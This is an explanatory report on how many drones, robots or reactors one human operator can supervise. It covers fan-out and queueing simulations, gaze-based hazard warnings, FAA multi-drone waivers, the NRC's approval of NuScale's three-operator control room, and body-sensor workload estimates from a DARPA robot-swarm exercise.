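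The comparison between sessions is more reliable because every participant completed both. Waiting in the queue and waiting unnoticed both increased when there was more replanning (p = 0.001 for each). The experiment gives good reason to think that unnoticed problems can matter more than queues, and that they get worse as demands rise. Its results cannot establish that the loss of capacity is 36% or 67% on any other system, and they cannot be used to rank the four designs reliably.

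### Simulating the operator

The revised formula also treats the wait as fixed, but waiting time depends on the number of machines, so a wait measured with four aircraft is a poor guide to the wait with eight. The figures below use the earlier example, but with times that vary randomly around averages of 600 and 80 seconds and an operator who notices every problem immediately.

| Machines | Operator busy | Average wait in the queue (seconds) | Machines working at any moment |
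|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 35 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 64% | 72 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 79% | 128 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 96% | 318 | 7.2 |

(The wait of 35 seconds for four machines matches the experiment by coincidence, since the 600 seconds are invented.)

A waiting machine makes no new requests, so passing 8.5 machines causes no abrupt change, and the backlog cannot grow without limit as it did in the control room example. But each extra machine contributes less. Going from eight machines to twelve adds only 1.3 to the number working and 2.7 to the number waiting or getting help. The right number therefore depends on how long a machine can safely wait. An average wait of two minutes may be acceptable for a ground robot that can stop, but not for an aircraft heading towards a hazard.

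These figures come from a standard queueing model with simple assumptions. For more realistic cases, researchers use discrete-event simulation, in which a program keeps a clock and a list of coming events, such as an aircraft reaching its target. The program moves the clock to the next event and updates the state of the operator and the machines. When the operator starts a task, the program picks the task's length at random from a range based on measured times and adds the task's end to the list. Planners can run many simulated missions to see how waits and losses vary, and can change the number of machines without recruiting new participants.

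In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) describe a simulation with four components: how a robot's condition changes while the operator is helping it, how it changes while the operator is not, how long the operator takes to choose a robot, and which one the operator chooses. They had 16 people run eight-minute search missions with two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The operators sent robots into an unmapped building to collect objects, and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end.

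The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while losses kept rising with team size, so scores were highest with four to six robots. People with eight robots could have done as well as those with six by leaving two outside. Three did use fewer, but most sent too many in and then spent the last minute trying to get them out, often without having collected anything. The maximum thus depended partly on whether operators recognised that they had too many robots, and managers can't assume that operators will leave the extra ones unused.

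Crandall and colleagues also used their simulation to calculate which robots an operator should help first in each minute of the mission. After a second study with people, they concluded that such a model should guide operators' attention without dictating it. Small changes in the situation could make the model much less accurate, and operators needed freedom to use their own judgement.

A simulation that assumes people are equally attentive at every level of demand will also misjudge how waiting times change when a planner adds machines. In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) had 74 people supervise a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. They found that high utilisation went with longer delays in switching attention to a vehicle that needed it, and built this relationship into their simulation.

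Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator takes ten seconds to notice a problem when busy half the time and 40 seconds when busy 80% of the time. A planner who measured the ten-second delay with a small team of aircraft, and assumed it would stay the same for a larger team that kept the operator busy 80% of the time, would underestimate each wait by 30 seconds, before counting any extra time in the queue.

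With the measured relationship included, the simulation reproduced the experimental data more accurately and better predicted results for other combinations of vehicles. Those predictions are the harder test, because a model with an added delay can easily fit the data used to estimate that delay. With 74 participants, the evidence is also much firmer than in the four-aircraft experiment. But Donmez and colleagues found the delays at high utilisation, and people can also lose track of events because they are bored, so the simulation may predict performance poorly on a night shift in which almost nothing happens.

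McDonald's 2010 undergraduate thesis, *A discrete event simulation model for unstructured supervisory control of unmanned vehicles*, extended the method to several operators who share a group of vehicles. McDonald compared the simulation's predictions with data from one experiment and tested how sensitive the predictions were to changes in the inputs. The thesis concluded that the approach works even when researchers cannot clearly observe when new tasks arrive. This difficulty is common in searches, where operators partly decide for themselves what needs doing.

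### Predicting a missed hazard

Fan-out and simulation help planners before a mission. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and George Mason University adapted these ideas to predict, during a task, when an operator was about to miss something. Their dynamic overload model used eye tracking to estimate where the operator's attention was.

In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues describe a simulation with five drones, seven targets and 18 hazard areas. One hazard moved every four seconds, so a safe route could suddenly become dangerous. Operators had to steer drones around the hazards and, when a drone reached its target, search a photograph for an object. During the search they could not control the map, but the drones kept moving.

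The model had three inputs, each based on a part of the fan-out formula:

- how long the operator had looked at the drone and hazard in question, as a measure of attention to the problem
- how many times the operator's gaze had settled on irrelevant objects, as a measure of competing demands
- how much time there was between the moment the drone's route first crossed the hazard and the predicted moment of contact, as a measure of neglect time

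Every half second, the model used these inputs to calculate the probability that the drone would suffer damage. If the probability passed a threshold, the hazard flashed blue. An operator already looking at the hazard would be less likely to get a warning than one looking elsewhere. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, found that these warnings halved the rate of damage compared with no warnings.

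That is a large effect, but comparing gaze-based warnings with no warnings cannot show whether the eye tracking was necessary. A simpler system could flash whenever a route crossed a hazard. Gartenberg and colleagues tested such a system and found that people made different kinds of mistakes with it. The simple warnings came earlier, and people made more errors of memory and planning, such as noticing the danger, deciding to do something else first and not returning in time. With the later, gaze-based warnings, they more often failed to see the problem in time.

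They also ran a version in which a random hazard flashed whenever the model predicted damage. The number and timing of the warnings stayed about the same, but people made more errors than with accurate warnings. An alerting effect alone would not explain this difference. However, the false warnings may have misled people, which would make the accurate ones look better by comparison.

The active scheduling aid also warned operators about workload, but with much worse results than the dynamic model. It showed busy periods up to 15 minutes away and prompted operators to rearrange the plan, whereas the dynamic model directed them to one drone in immediate danger, and a quick change of route was usually enough. But the dynamic model needed a working eye tracker. In the comparison of accurate and random warnings, the researchers had to discard data from seven of 29 students because of eye-tracking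 problems. In a real control room, the system would need a safe way to warn operators whose gaze it could not track.

### Recent trials with delivery drones

Later studies have used larger fleets with more automation. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson) uses data from a NASA simulation in which each pilot supervised 12 food delivery drones over San Diego. Twice in each 15-minute trial, the authorities closed part of the airspace, for example at the request of the fire department, and the pilot had to reroute two or four drones. Because of COVID-19 restrictions, pilots watched by video and told a researcher which commands to enter.

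The team trained a machine-learning model to predict whether pilots would give high or low ratings on the NASA-TLX, based on their response times and number of commands. It was right about 75% of the time for mental demand, 76% for effort, 66% for time pressure and 64% for frustration. Since the researchers divided the ratings at the median, guessing would be right about half the time. The time until the pilot sent the first new instruction to a drone was among the best predictors for all four scales.

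These accuracies are probably too optimistic. Only ten pilots provided usable data, with four trials each, so there were at most 40 ratings per scale. The researchers tried every combination of seven measurements with nine ways of dividing the data, or 1,143 possibilities for each scale, and reported the most accurate. They also assigned data to training and test sets at random, so a pilot's trials could appear in both. The model may be less accurate for new pilots.

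Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) reports a more reassuring result from Oregon State University and Wing, a drone delivery company. Julie Adams told the group, which studies how several operators can share many aircraft, that pilots' workload and situation awareness hardly differed between supervising 10 and 24 "nests", the sites where the drones are based. Pilots with more nests interacted with the system more often, but their workload stayed low to moderate. Adams said the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did.

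This suggests that fleet size matters little when the drones fly themselves and rarely need help. In the fan-out formula, a very long neglect time gives a very high maximum number of drones. But the trials may never have approached the pilots' limit, since their workload was moderate at most. When pilots had to deal with two conflicts with other aircraft, their situation awareness fell even though their measured workload was at its lowest, so a supervisor who looked only at workload might have thought they were coping especially well.

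At the same meeting, Mike Politowicz described NASA Langley's plan for drones that develop faults. An operator with several aircraft would hand an "unhealthy" one to a colleague, who could concentrate on it. The handover reduces the original operator's load only if it is quick and somebody is free to take the aircraft, and a fault that affects the whole fleet could leave nobody free.

### How many drones US rules allow

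In the United States, section 107.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) forbids anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time. Companies and public agencies can ask the FAA to waive this rule. In one waiver, the FAA (2026) allowed a single pilot to command several drones beyond the pilot's line of sight.

The number of drones one pilot may fly is closer to the numbers in the early experiments than to the fleets in recent trials. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, by the American drone maker Skydio, says the company's software lets one pilot safely operate up to four drones. DroneXL (2026) describes the FAA's approval of multi-drone flying for Skydio as a way to avoid needing a dedicated pilot for every dock, the station from which a drone launches. According to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders With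 New BVLOS, SGI and Stadium Tools*, the FAA has approved some delivery and farming operations in which one pilot flies several drones, but it still reviews public safety uses case by case.

Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has a waiver for up to six drones per pilot. Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six Drones at Once* reports that the company calculates one pilot position could support at least 18 installed systems, because each drone flies for up to eight hours a day. That works if the flights are spread evenly over 24 hours. If a storm set off alarms at ten properties at once, four drones would have to stay on the ground or another pilot would have to take them.

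Part 108, a set of rules proposed in August 2025, would make flights beyond the operator's line of sight routine. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency would still judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case. The fact sheet gives no maximum ratio of drones to operators and no method for calculating one, whereas the FAA does have traffic limits for controllers. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule had been under federal review since 10 July 2026 and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it.

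The proposal would require flight coordinators for larger or riskier operations. They would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary, but would not need a pilot's certificate. The participants in the NASA delivery study were all certified drone pilots, Air Force pilots or both, so a company that used such results to justify a large fleet would need to show that its own coordinators notice problems as quickly.

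## One control room for twelve reactors: testing a staffing plan against the worst case

In the United States, federal rules set the number of licensed operators a nuclear plant must have. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, wanted to run up to twelve of them from one control room with far fewer operators than those rules implied. To persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it looked for the combinations of events that would create the highest workload for operators and tested crews on them in a simulator.

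### From twelve operators to three

The staffing rule, section 50.54(m) of the NRC's regulations, contains a table of minimum crews, but the table does not cover more than two reactors run from one control room. Another clause requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which would mean up to twelve operators at a full NuScale plant. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) that a footnote to the table suggests a crew of six for three reactors with a common control room.

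In September 2015, NuScale proposed the same number for twelve reactors, and the NRC later accepted it. NuScale then tested a crew half that size, which the NRC approved in May 2021. *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (NuScale, 2021) contains the approved plan, the NRC's evaluation and NuScale's answers to the NRC's questions.

| Plan | Reactors | Senior reactor operators | Reactor operators | Total |
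|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing table, as the advisory committee read it | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| NuScale's first proposal | Up to 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Plan approved in 2021 | Up to 12 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Of the three operators, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed operator must be at the controls, but the third can be anywhere on the site. A plant needs an extra senior operator to supervise whenever staff move fuel. The approval does not change the rule, so a future plant owner would have to request an exemption and use NuScale's plan to justify it.

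The smaller crew has no shift technical advisor, a post the NRC created after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident so that the supervisor could consult someone with engineering expertise. NuScale identified 27 tasks in its review of the advisor's duties. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the supervisor already had, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were administrative notices that could wait.

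This count suggests that the supervisor would gain little extra work, but it doesn't measure the value of a second opinion. Much of the cross-checking during the shuttle leak would have looked like duplication on a task list. Under NuScale's plan, the second senior operator can give the supervisor independent advice but must also do a reactor operator's work. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, Bley, a member of the advisory committee, agreed with removing the post but called this "narrow agreement" that applied only to NuScale's plant and practices.

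### Finding the hardest combinations

NuScale began with a task analysis, a list of everything the operators would have to do. For each task, analysts estimated the time available, the time required, the workload and the number of people needed. They then assigned the tasks to crew positions and considered whether each person could still keep track of their own area.

A task analysis can show that each job is manageable without showing what happens when several jobs coincide. NuScale therefore built scenarios around three kinds of trouble:

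- a very unlikely accident in which several safety systems fail and operators must add water to prevent damage to a reactor core
- an event that disturbs several reactors at once, such as a loss of outside power
- a large failure of automation, or of the ordinary controls and displays

NuScale's engineers did not think the plant could realistically lose all its ordinary digital controls, because the design has several layers of backup. They included this scenario anyway because it would cover many smaller failures.

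Each scenario combined three types of task. Operators had to do the primary tasks, which were the point of the scenario, and the dependent tasks that supported them. They could put off independent tasks, such as routine paperwork, if they were too busy, so these also served as side tasks that could reveal a lack of spare capacity.

For the three-person crew, NuScale used a computer program to pick the initial events at random from its list of high-workload tasks. Scenario writers then added details, aiming to cover 70% of the operating conditions listed in NRC guidance. Random selection made it harder to favour events that the crew would handle well, although the list included only tasks that NuScale had already thought of. NuScale employees who were former licensed operators and had helped design the control room then tried out each scenario to check and time it.

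### The simulator tests

Two crews of six completed three scenarios each in August 2016. In May 2019, two crews of three did the same with new scenarios. According to NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020), both crews ran the same scenario on the same day, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, so they had little chance to discuss it. The six participants had taken part in an earlier and larger test of the control room, for which they had received 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours in the simulator. They practised for another 30 hours before the new test. Some had worked at commercial plants or on the Navy's reactors, and others had never operated a reactor.

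In one scenario, a reactor lost cooling water and the crew could do nothing to prevent core damage. Another combined a serious accident at one reactor with further events at a second. In the third, an event affected every reactor and the crew had to shut them all down by hand, but was not under time pressure.

Four observers watched each run. At set points, the operators rated their workload on the NASA-TLX and answered questions about the state of the plant, what would change next and who was responsible for which task. To pass, they had to finish certain tasks within time limits and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the malfunction that caused it. NuScale removed many of the other pass criteria and most details of the scenarios from the public version of its report.

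Both crews met all the criteria. They completed every task except one administrative job with no time limit, which one crew dropped to deal with a disturbance. On the 100-point workload scale, the average was 21 for the first reactor operator, 18 for the supervisor and 13 for the second reactor operator. Answers to the situation awareness questions were 97% correct on average, and no score was below 90%. The highest single workload rating was 80, which one supervisor gave for frustration in the scenario the crew could not win.

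Six successful runs are limited evidence by themselves. Crews that failed 39% of scenarios like these would still pass six in a row about 5% of the time. The ratings may also be too favourable, because three of the six participants worked for NuScale and were judging their employer's plan. NuScale reported no sign of bias.

The time margins are more convincing. Before the 2019 test, the three-person crews rehearsed on the scenarios from 2016, which allows a direct comparison of crew sizes. In one scenario, operators had to inject water into a reactor within 56 minutes, and the pass mark was 75% of that time, or 42 minutes.

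| Crew | Time to inject water (minutes) | Share of the 56 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Six operators, first crew | 12 | 21% |
| Six operators, second crew | 14 | 25% |
| Three operators, first crew | 10 | 18% |
| Three operators, second crew | 15 | 27% |

Halving the crew made no clear difference. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller crews used a later version of the simulator and had trained extensively on the design. NuScale also could not rule out that they had seen the old scenarios, which were on a company drive, although it thought this unlikely. But the slowest crew would still have passed if it had taken twice as long.

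Earlier simulator experiments with nuclear crews were less reassuring about workload. Smaller crews reported a higher workload than crews of four, especially the person with two roles, but performed no worse. NuScale's supervisor also has two roles, because the post includes the shift manager's duties. In a 2010 experiment by Eitrheim and colleagues, crews of three performed tasks better when running one nuclear process but had better situation awareness when running two. With two, they may have neglected some tasks to keep an overview. A situation awareness score of 97% therefore doesn't show whether a crew does the right things in time, which has to be measured separately.

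A staffing plan also covers how the crew divides the work, not just how many people are in it. *Staffing in small modular reactors* describes a study in which licensed operators ran a six-reactor simulator without being told how to organise themselves, and they divided responsibility in different ways. NuScale's plan specifies that one operator mainly monitors all the reactors, which frees the others to concentrate on particular tasks. The plan's test results apply to three people working this way and may not hold for three who divide the work differently.

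### What the NRC's reviewers questioned

The NRC judged the plan mainly by two guidance documents. NUREG-1791 (2005) covers requests to depart from the staffing rule. Reviewers who follow it decide whether the public would be about as safe as under the existing rule, and look especially at the conditions that challenge operators most. NUREG-0711 (2012) covers human factors more generally. It calls for a simulator that closely matches the planned control room and for participants who vary in age, skill and experience. It also states that test designers should not pick participants for good performance or use only familiar scenarios that end well.

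NRC staff watched recordings of the 2019 runs and sent NuScale 15 questions. One was about NuScale's claim that the workload in the scenarios "bounds" what operators would face, meaning that they should expect nothing worse. NuScale withdrew the word and wrote that the workload was "representative of the highest-workload conditions the operators might face". This claim is much weaker, because scenarios can be representative of high-workload conditions without including the worst case.

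The reviewers also noticed that all three operators were in the control room when each scenario began, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere. NuScale replied that starting with one operator absent would have tested little except the crew's ability to call that person back. The NRC accepted this because two people would always be in the room and one person could carry out either of the plant's important emergency actions. Still, the tests did not measure how two operators cope until the third returns and has to be briefed.

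In some runs, the supervisor spent a lot of time on the telephone while the other two were busy with the plant. The NRC asked NuScale to state what help it had assumed from people outside the crew. The approved plan depends on these assumptions:

- a separate team handles refuelling
- a work control centre takes over some of the administration when the crew is busy
- another employee, who does not need an operator's licence, talks to outside agencies during an emergency
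- the three operators have no firefighting or medical duties

An owner who changes any of these must work out the effect on the crew before using the plan. The count of three leaves out several people the crew relies on.

The approval also depends on the reactor. Operators must not have to do anything in a design-basis event, an accident that the plant's designers must plan for. Rarer accidents must require no more than two important actions, both easy to recognise and possible for one operator to carry out from the control room. The displays must also show the state of each reactor's safety functions and link directly to the right procedures. These conditions matter because NuScale was already planning to raise the output of each reactor from 50 to 60 megawatts, which could have changed what operators needed to do. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*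 lists the staffing plan among the reports for a newer NuScale design, but that design's control room was still unfinished when NRC staff evaluated it.

### Faults that nobody put in a scenario

The main objection to this method is that designers can test only the events they think of. With twelve reactors in one building, the most worrying unforeseen event is one that causes correlated demand, where several requests for help arrive together because they share a cause. A software error might show wrong readings for several reactors while a real fault developed in one of them. The operators would then have to work out which readings to trust as well as what to do. Testing more scenarios would help a little, but it could not rule out such a case.

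NuScale replies that its reactors give operators time. In an emergency, each reactor can shut down and cool itself passively, without pumps or operator action. According to the advisory committee, nobody would need to intervene for 72 hours in any design-basis event. Designers usually protect operators by giving them fewer tasks or more colleagues. Giving them more time to act also helps, because tasks that can wait three days can be queued with little harm.

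A rough calculation shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose a shared fault left all twelve reactors needing water within 56 minutes. If two operators worked on separate reactors and took 15 minutes for each, the slowest time in the tests, they would finish six reactors in 45 minutes. They would finish the next two at 60 minutes, four minutes too late. All twelve would take 90 minutes. If the operators had 72 hours instead, those 90 minutes would be about 2% of the time available.

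NuScale considers even one accident of this kind extremely unlikely, so the invented case of twelve is deliberately extreme. In that case, a third operator at the controls would raise the number of reactors saved from six to nine. The company's argument that more operators would not improve the chances of completing an important action is plausible for one simple action at one reactor, but it does not hold here.

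The 72 hours also apply only to accidents that the designers have analysed, and depend on the safety systems of each reactor working independently. A hidden fault common to all those systems could remove the extra time when the crew needed it, so the advisory committee said that it would check this independence when a company applied to build a plant.

Extra time also doesn't help if operators misunderstand the problem, as they did at Milford Haven. The advisory committee warned that NuScale's operators might become over-confident because the computer displays do so much for them. It recommended drills in which the displays fail partially and confusingly as well as completely. It also wanted independent engineers to join the first crews until those crews had experience running several reactors at once.

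The committee supported the plan because of the reactor's safety features, the better displays and the simulator results taken together. This seems right, because six simulator runs would be a weak basis for cutting the crew of a reactor that needed quick action, but they are reasonable support for a small crew at a plant where operators have time to correct most mistakes. The committee called the decision a major departure from decades of practice and said it could set a "strong precedent". The danger is that other companies will copy the number of operators without having reactors that give them as much time to respond.

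### Staffing under the new rules

The NRC has since made this kind of case-by-case argument part of its ordinary licensing process. It announced the final version of Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, on 25 March 2026. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that the rules would take effect 30 days after their scheduled publication on 3 April. Companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52, but the law firm K&L Gates notes that alternative staffing approaches under those parts would require exemptions.

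Under Part 53, an applicant proposes the number of licensed operators, their positions and their qualifications for all modes of operation. Under NRC guidance for reviewers, the proposed staffing should suit the plant's design, how it operates and the operators' workload. The applicant must also explain how operators will get engineering help in situations their training and procedures do not cover. The rules therefore keep the purpose of the old technical advisor role without requiring an advisor on every shift.

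Part 53 goes further for "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", plants whose safety case does not depend on any human action to control an accident. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones. Whether a plant qualifies depends on an analysis of accidents its designers have foreseen, so the objection to NuScale's scenarios applies too. Lighter licensing is easiest to defend if the plant would also stay safe for a long time after an event outside that analysis.

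The rules may also make remote operation possible. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* lists it, along with reduced staffing, among the approaches that Part 53 allows. An applicant would still have to convince the NRC that a particular plant could be run safely this way. NuScale's tests would provide only part of the evidence, because its operators shared a room and the plan assumed other staff were on site. A remote crew could lose its connection to several reactors at once, so its staffing plan would have to show how long each reactor could be safely left alone and who could reach it in that time.

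## One commander and more than 100 robots: estimating workload from body sensors

NuScale's operators rated their workload only at set points in each test, so the ratings could have missed short peaks in between. Sensors worn on the body can give a reading every few seconds. In November 2021, researchers used them on people commanding a swarm of small robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. This was the last of six field exercises in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

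### The swarm and its commanders

Two commanders took turns directing the robots. Both had worked on the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, so their results are a poor guide to how a new operator would perform. The researchers collected usable data in twelve shifts. Because of rain, the first four took place in a hotel conference room, where the commanders directed only simulated robots.

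The physical robots were small drones and wheeled ground vehicles that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for coded tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives, intelligence and a high-value target. Some tags could disable a robot over Bluetooth.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset, held two controllers and looked at a three-dimensional model of the town. An icon for each robot showed its battery level, connection and current task. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan that the commander could launch in phases. The commander could also order prepared tactics, such as surveying a building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes and returned when their batteries ran low.

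The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On 16 November, the team placed 91 physical robots in the launch area, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated robots, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. Simulated robots carried out their tasks automatically and never blocked each other's paths, so they probably created less work for the commander than physical ones. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reported that one person directed 130 robots, but none of the measured shifts with a single commander had that many physical robots.

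### From a heartbeat to a workload score

The algorithm divides workload into five components, each with its own signals. Adams and her colleagues call only one of these cognitive workload. Much of the field data was missing.

| Component | Signals | Gaps in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate, heart rate variability, noise level | Most noise readings |
| Physical | Heart rate, breathing rate, posture | Brief interruptions |
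| Auditory | Noise level | Most noise readings |
| Speech | Speaking rate, pitch, loudness, voice activity | Nearly all data in six of the twelve shifts |
| Visual | Eye movements and pupils | All data, because the eye tracker did not fit with the headset |

A chest strap recorded the heart, breathing and posture signals, a headset microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table recorded noise. For most components, the algorithm takes the last 30 seconds of each signal and calculates its average, its variability and two measures of whether it is rising or falling. A separate neural network turns these numbers into an estimate for each component. Every five seconds, the algorithm adds up the components, giving them equal weight, and rescales the total:

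overall score = 100 × (measured components + average values for missing components) ÷ 70.4

The highest total workload score in the model that supplied the training data is 70.4. A score of 25 or less counts as underload, and 60 or more as overload.

To train the networks, the researchers needed examples with known workload, but nobody can observe workload directly. They used IMPRINT Pro, a modelling tool in which analysts give each task a value for each component of workload. A conversation, for example, has a speech value of 4. The tool adds up the values of all the tasks a person is doing at once. The networks learned to reproduce these totals from the body signals of people using the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA simulation in which one person supervises one aircraft. The score therefore estimates the total a task model would give, which may differ from the strain a person experiences.

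An earlier version of the algorithm did well in the laboratory. *A Diagnostic Human Workload Assessment Algorithm for Human-Robot Teams* (Heard, Heald and colleagues, 2018) used data from 18 people working beside a robot and 30 people supervising a simulated aircraft. The table shows how often the algorithm classified overall workload correctly.

| Training data | Tested on work beside a robot | Tested on aircraft supervision |
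|---|---|---|
| Work beside a robot | 96% | 67% |
| Aircraft supervision | 90% | 100% |
| Both | 95% | 100% |

The version that scored 67% could not detect overload at all, which is a serious failure. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because that version took its visual, speech and auditory values directly from IMPRINT Pro, which also supplied the correct answers. The sensors therefore had to account for only part of the total.

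### Twelve shifts

The table gives the results by shift, with the two commanders labelled A and B. The robot counts come mostly from briefings before each mission, and not all of those robots took off. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate each component from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the answers to a 100-point scale.

| Shift | Commander | Physical robots | Simulated robots | Average estimate | Estimates in overload | Average self-rating |
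|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 1 p.m. | A | 0 | 80 | 45 | 0.9% | 28 |
| 11 Nov, 3 p.m. | A | 0 | 26 | 52 | 9.5% | 22 |
| 11 Nov, 4:30 p.m. | B | 0 | 26 | 48 | 0% | 28 |
| 11 Nov, 6 p.m. | A | 0 | Up to 93 | 44 | 0% | 32 |
| 12 Nov | B | 55 | 25 | 49 | 3.3% | 37 |
| 13 Nov | A | 74 | 20 | 44 | 2.2% | 35 |
| 14 Nov | A | Up to 93 | Up to 118 | 43 | 0.5% | 37 |
| 16 Nov | B | 91 | 30 | 50 | 7.7% | 44 |
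| 17 Nov, noon | B | Up to 118 | Up to 125 | 50 | 6.1% | 33 |
| 17 Nov, 2 p.m. | A | 31 | 0 | 42 | 0% | 27 |
| 18 Nov, 10 a.m. | B | 27 | 0 | 48 | 2.3% | 29 |
| 18 Nov, 1:30 p.m. | Both, only A measured | 140 | 50 | 42 | 0% | 38 |

Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload. At five seconds each, that is about 31 minutes in nearly 17 hours. Eight of the twelve shifts had some overload, and none had any underload. But the researchers filled in missing components with average values, which made very low scores harder to reach.

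On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. In that period, 16% of the workload estimates indicated overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds the next day. The mobile network kept failing in strong wind, and the commander was trying to give orders through a system that did not work properly. Few if any physical robots were flying at the time.

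The estimates and the commanders' own ratings often disagreed. The 3 p.m. shift on 11 November had the highest average estimate and the lowest average self-rating. Across the twelve shifts, the two averages in the table were practically unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. For the eight shifts at the site, the correlation was about 0.26. With two people and so few shifts, neither correlation is precise. The ratings could also be wrong, as could the estimates. The ten-minute schedule of questions also missed peaks. On 17 November, a distraction prevented the one planned set of questions that would have coincided with a high estimate.

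### Why a few minutes of overload did little harm

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions even though their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. One explanation is that the commanders had spare capacity, but this can't be confirmed because the paper includes no minute-by-minute measure of mission performance to compare with the workload estimates. Heard, Baskaran and Adams (2022) point out in *Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions* that people can also perform well while overloaded and then decline.

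At least one commander did not feel they had capacity to spare. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says both commanders told her they had never felt unable to continue. But in the paper, commander A recalls feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose robots. The two statements are compatible, since a person can be at the limit and still carry on.

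The overload threshold may also be badly placed. Adams and colleagues note that their threshold of 60 matches the one in IMPRINT Pro. But they divided their totals by 70.4 and multiplied by 100, so a score of 60 corresponds to an original total of about 42. If IMPRINT Pro's threshold applies to the original totals, as seems likely, it would be about 85 on the rescaled scores. The highest score in the field was 70, so nobody was overloaded by that standard. The researchers also drew on earlier laboratory results for their threshold, so 60 may reasonably separate normal from very demanding laboratory conditions, but that doesn't mean an experienced commander starts to fail at that score.

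Stress probably raised some scores as well. At the start of the visitors' shift, commander B reported high stress, and the estimate for physical workload was 61, although the commander was not moving enough to explain it. The estimate was similar during that day's longest overload, which lasted more than three and a half minutes. The researchers also replaced the visual component with a constant, which may have hidden real peaks in a job that depended heavily on looking. The noise meter failed in every shift, and they filled in its missing readings with random values around the average. The score could therefore be too high or too low at any given moment.

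The best-supported explanation is help from the machines and other people. A robot disabled over Bluetooth went to a simulated medic or returned to the launch area without being ordered to. If the commander took two extra minutes to prepare the next tactic, most robots could finish their tasks, wait or fly home. A short overload is less dangerous when work can wait, as it can at NuScale's reactors.

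The "one commander" also relied on many other people. Staff changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed on orders. A team leader told the commander which tactics to use, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. However, both commanders said that talking to the team added to their workload. When they shared the swarm on the last day, commander A felt that the workload was lower, but commander B felt it was higher because of the extra coordination. The researchers measured only commander A, so the low estimate for that shift doesn't reflect the increase that commander B reported.

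### Commanding groups through prepared tactics

Shane Clark, who led the project at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, told Popular Science that the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals". Adams compares the tactics to plays in American football, which a quarterback chooses and then adjusts to the situation.

Commanding robots as a group can take much less work than commanding them one at a time. If choosing and instructing one robot took ten seconds, sending out 60 individually would take ten minutes. The first drones might need new batteries soon afterwards, because they could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. On 16 November, the commander prepared a single tactic for nearly 60 robots. Fan-out counts machines, so it is a poor measure of this work, which depends more on how many separate decisions the commander has to make.

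The commanders' accounts support this. Launching a prepared plan made them anxious but took little work. Picking individual robots was tedious and prone to error, and left them no attention for the wider mission. In one shift, the software could not reliably separate physical robots from simulated ones, so Commander A had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger staff in the launch area.

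A commander can therefore manage robots in groups only while the automation works. If the software that assigns robots fails, a commander with ten groups may suddenly have to manage 100 robots individually. A test in which everything works would not reveal this workload transition.

The workload estimates did not control anything during the exercise. The team added tools that made tactics easier to specify, and commander A thought the tools helped, but the paper does not report that the estimates prompted these changes.

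### Letting the estimate move the work

A system could use such estimates to take over tasks when the operator is overloaded and return them later. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) tested this on the NASA task battery. If three estimates in a row showed overload, or if a model predicted poor performance one minute ahead, the system automated every task the operator was not working on. It returned the tasks after three underload estimates or a prediction of good performance. It could also change how it communicated, such as by delaying a spoken alert while the operator was talking.

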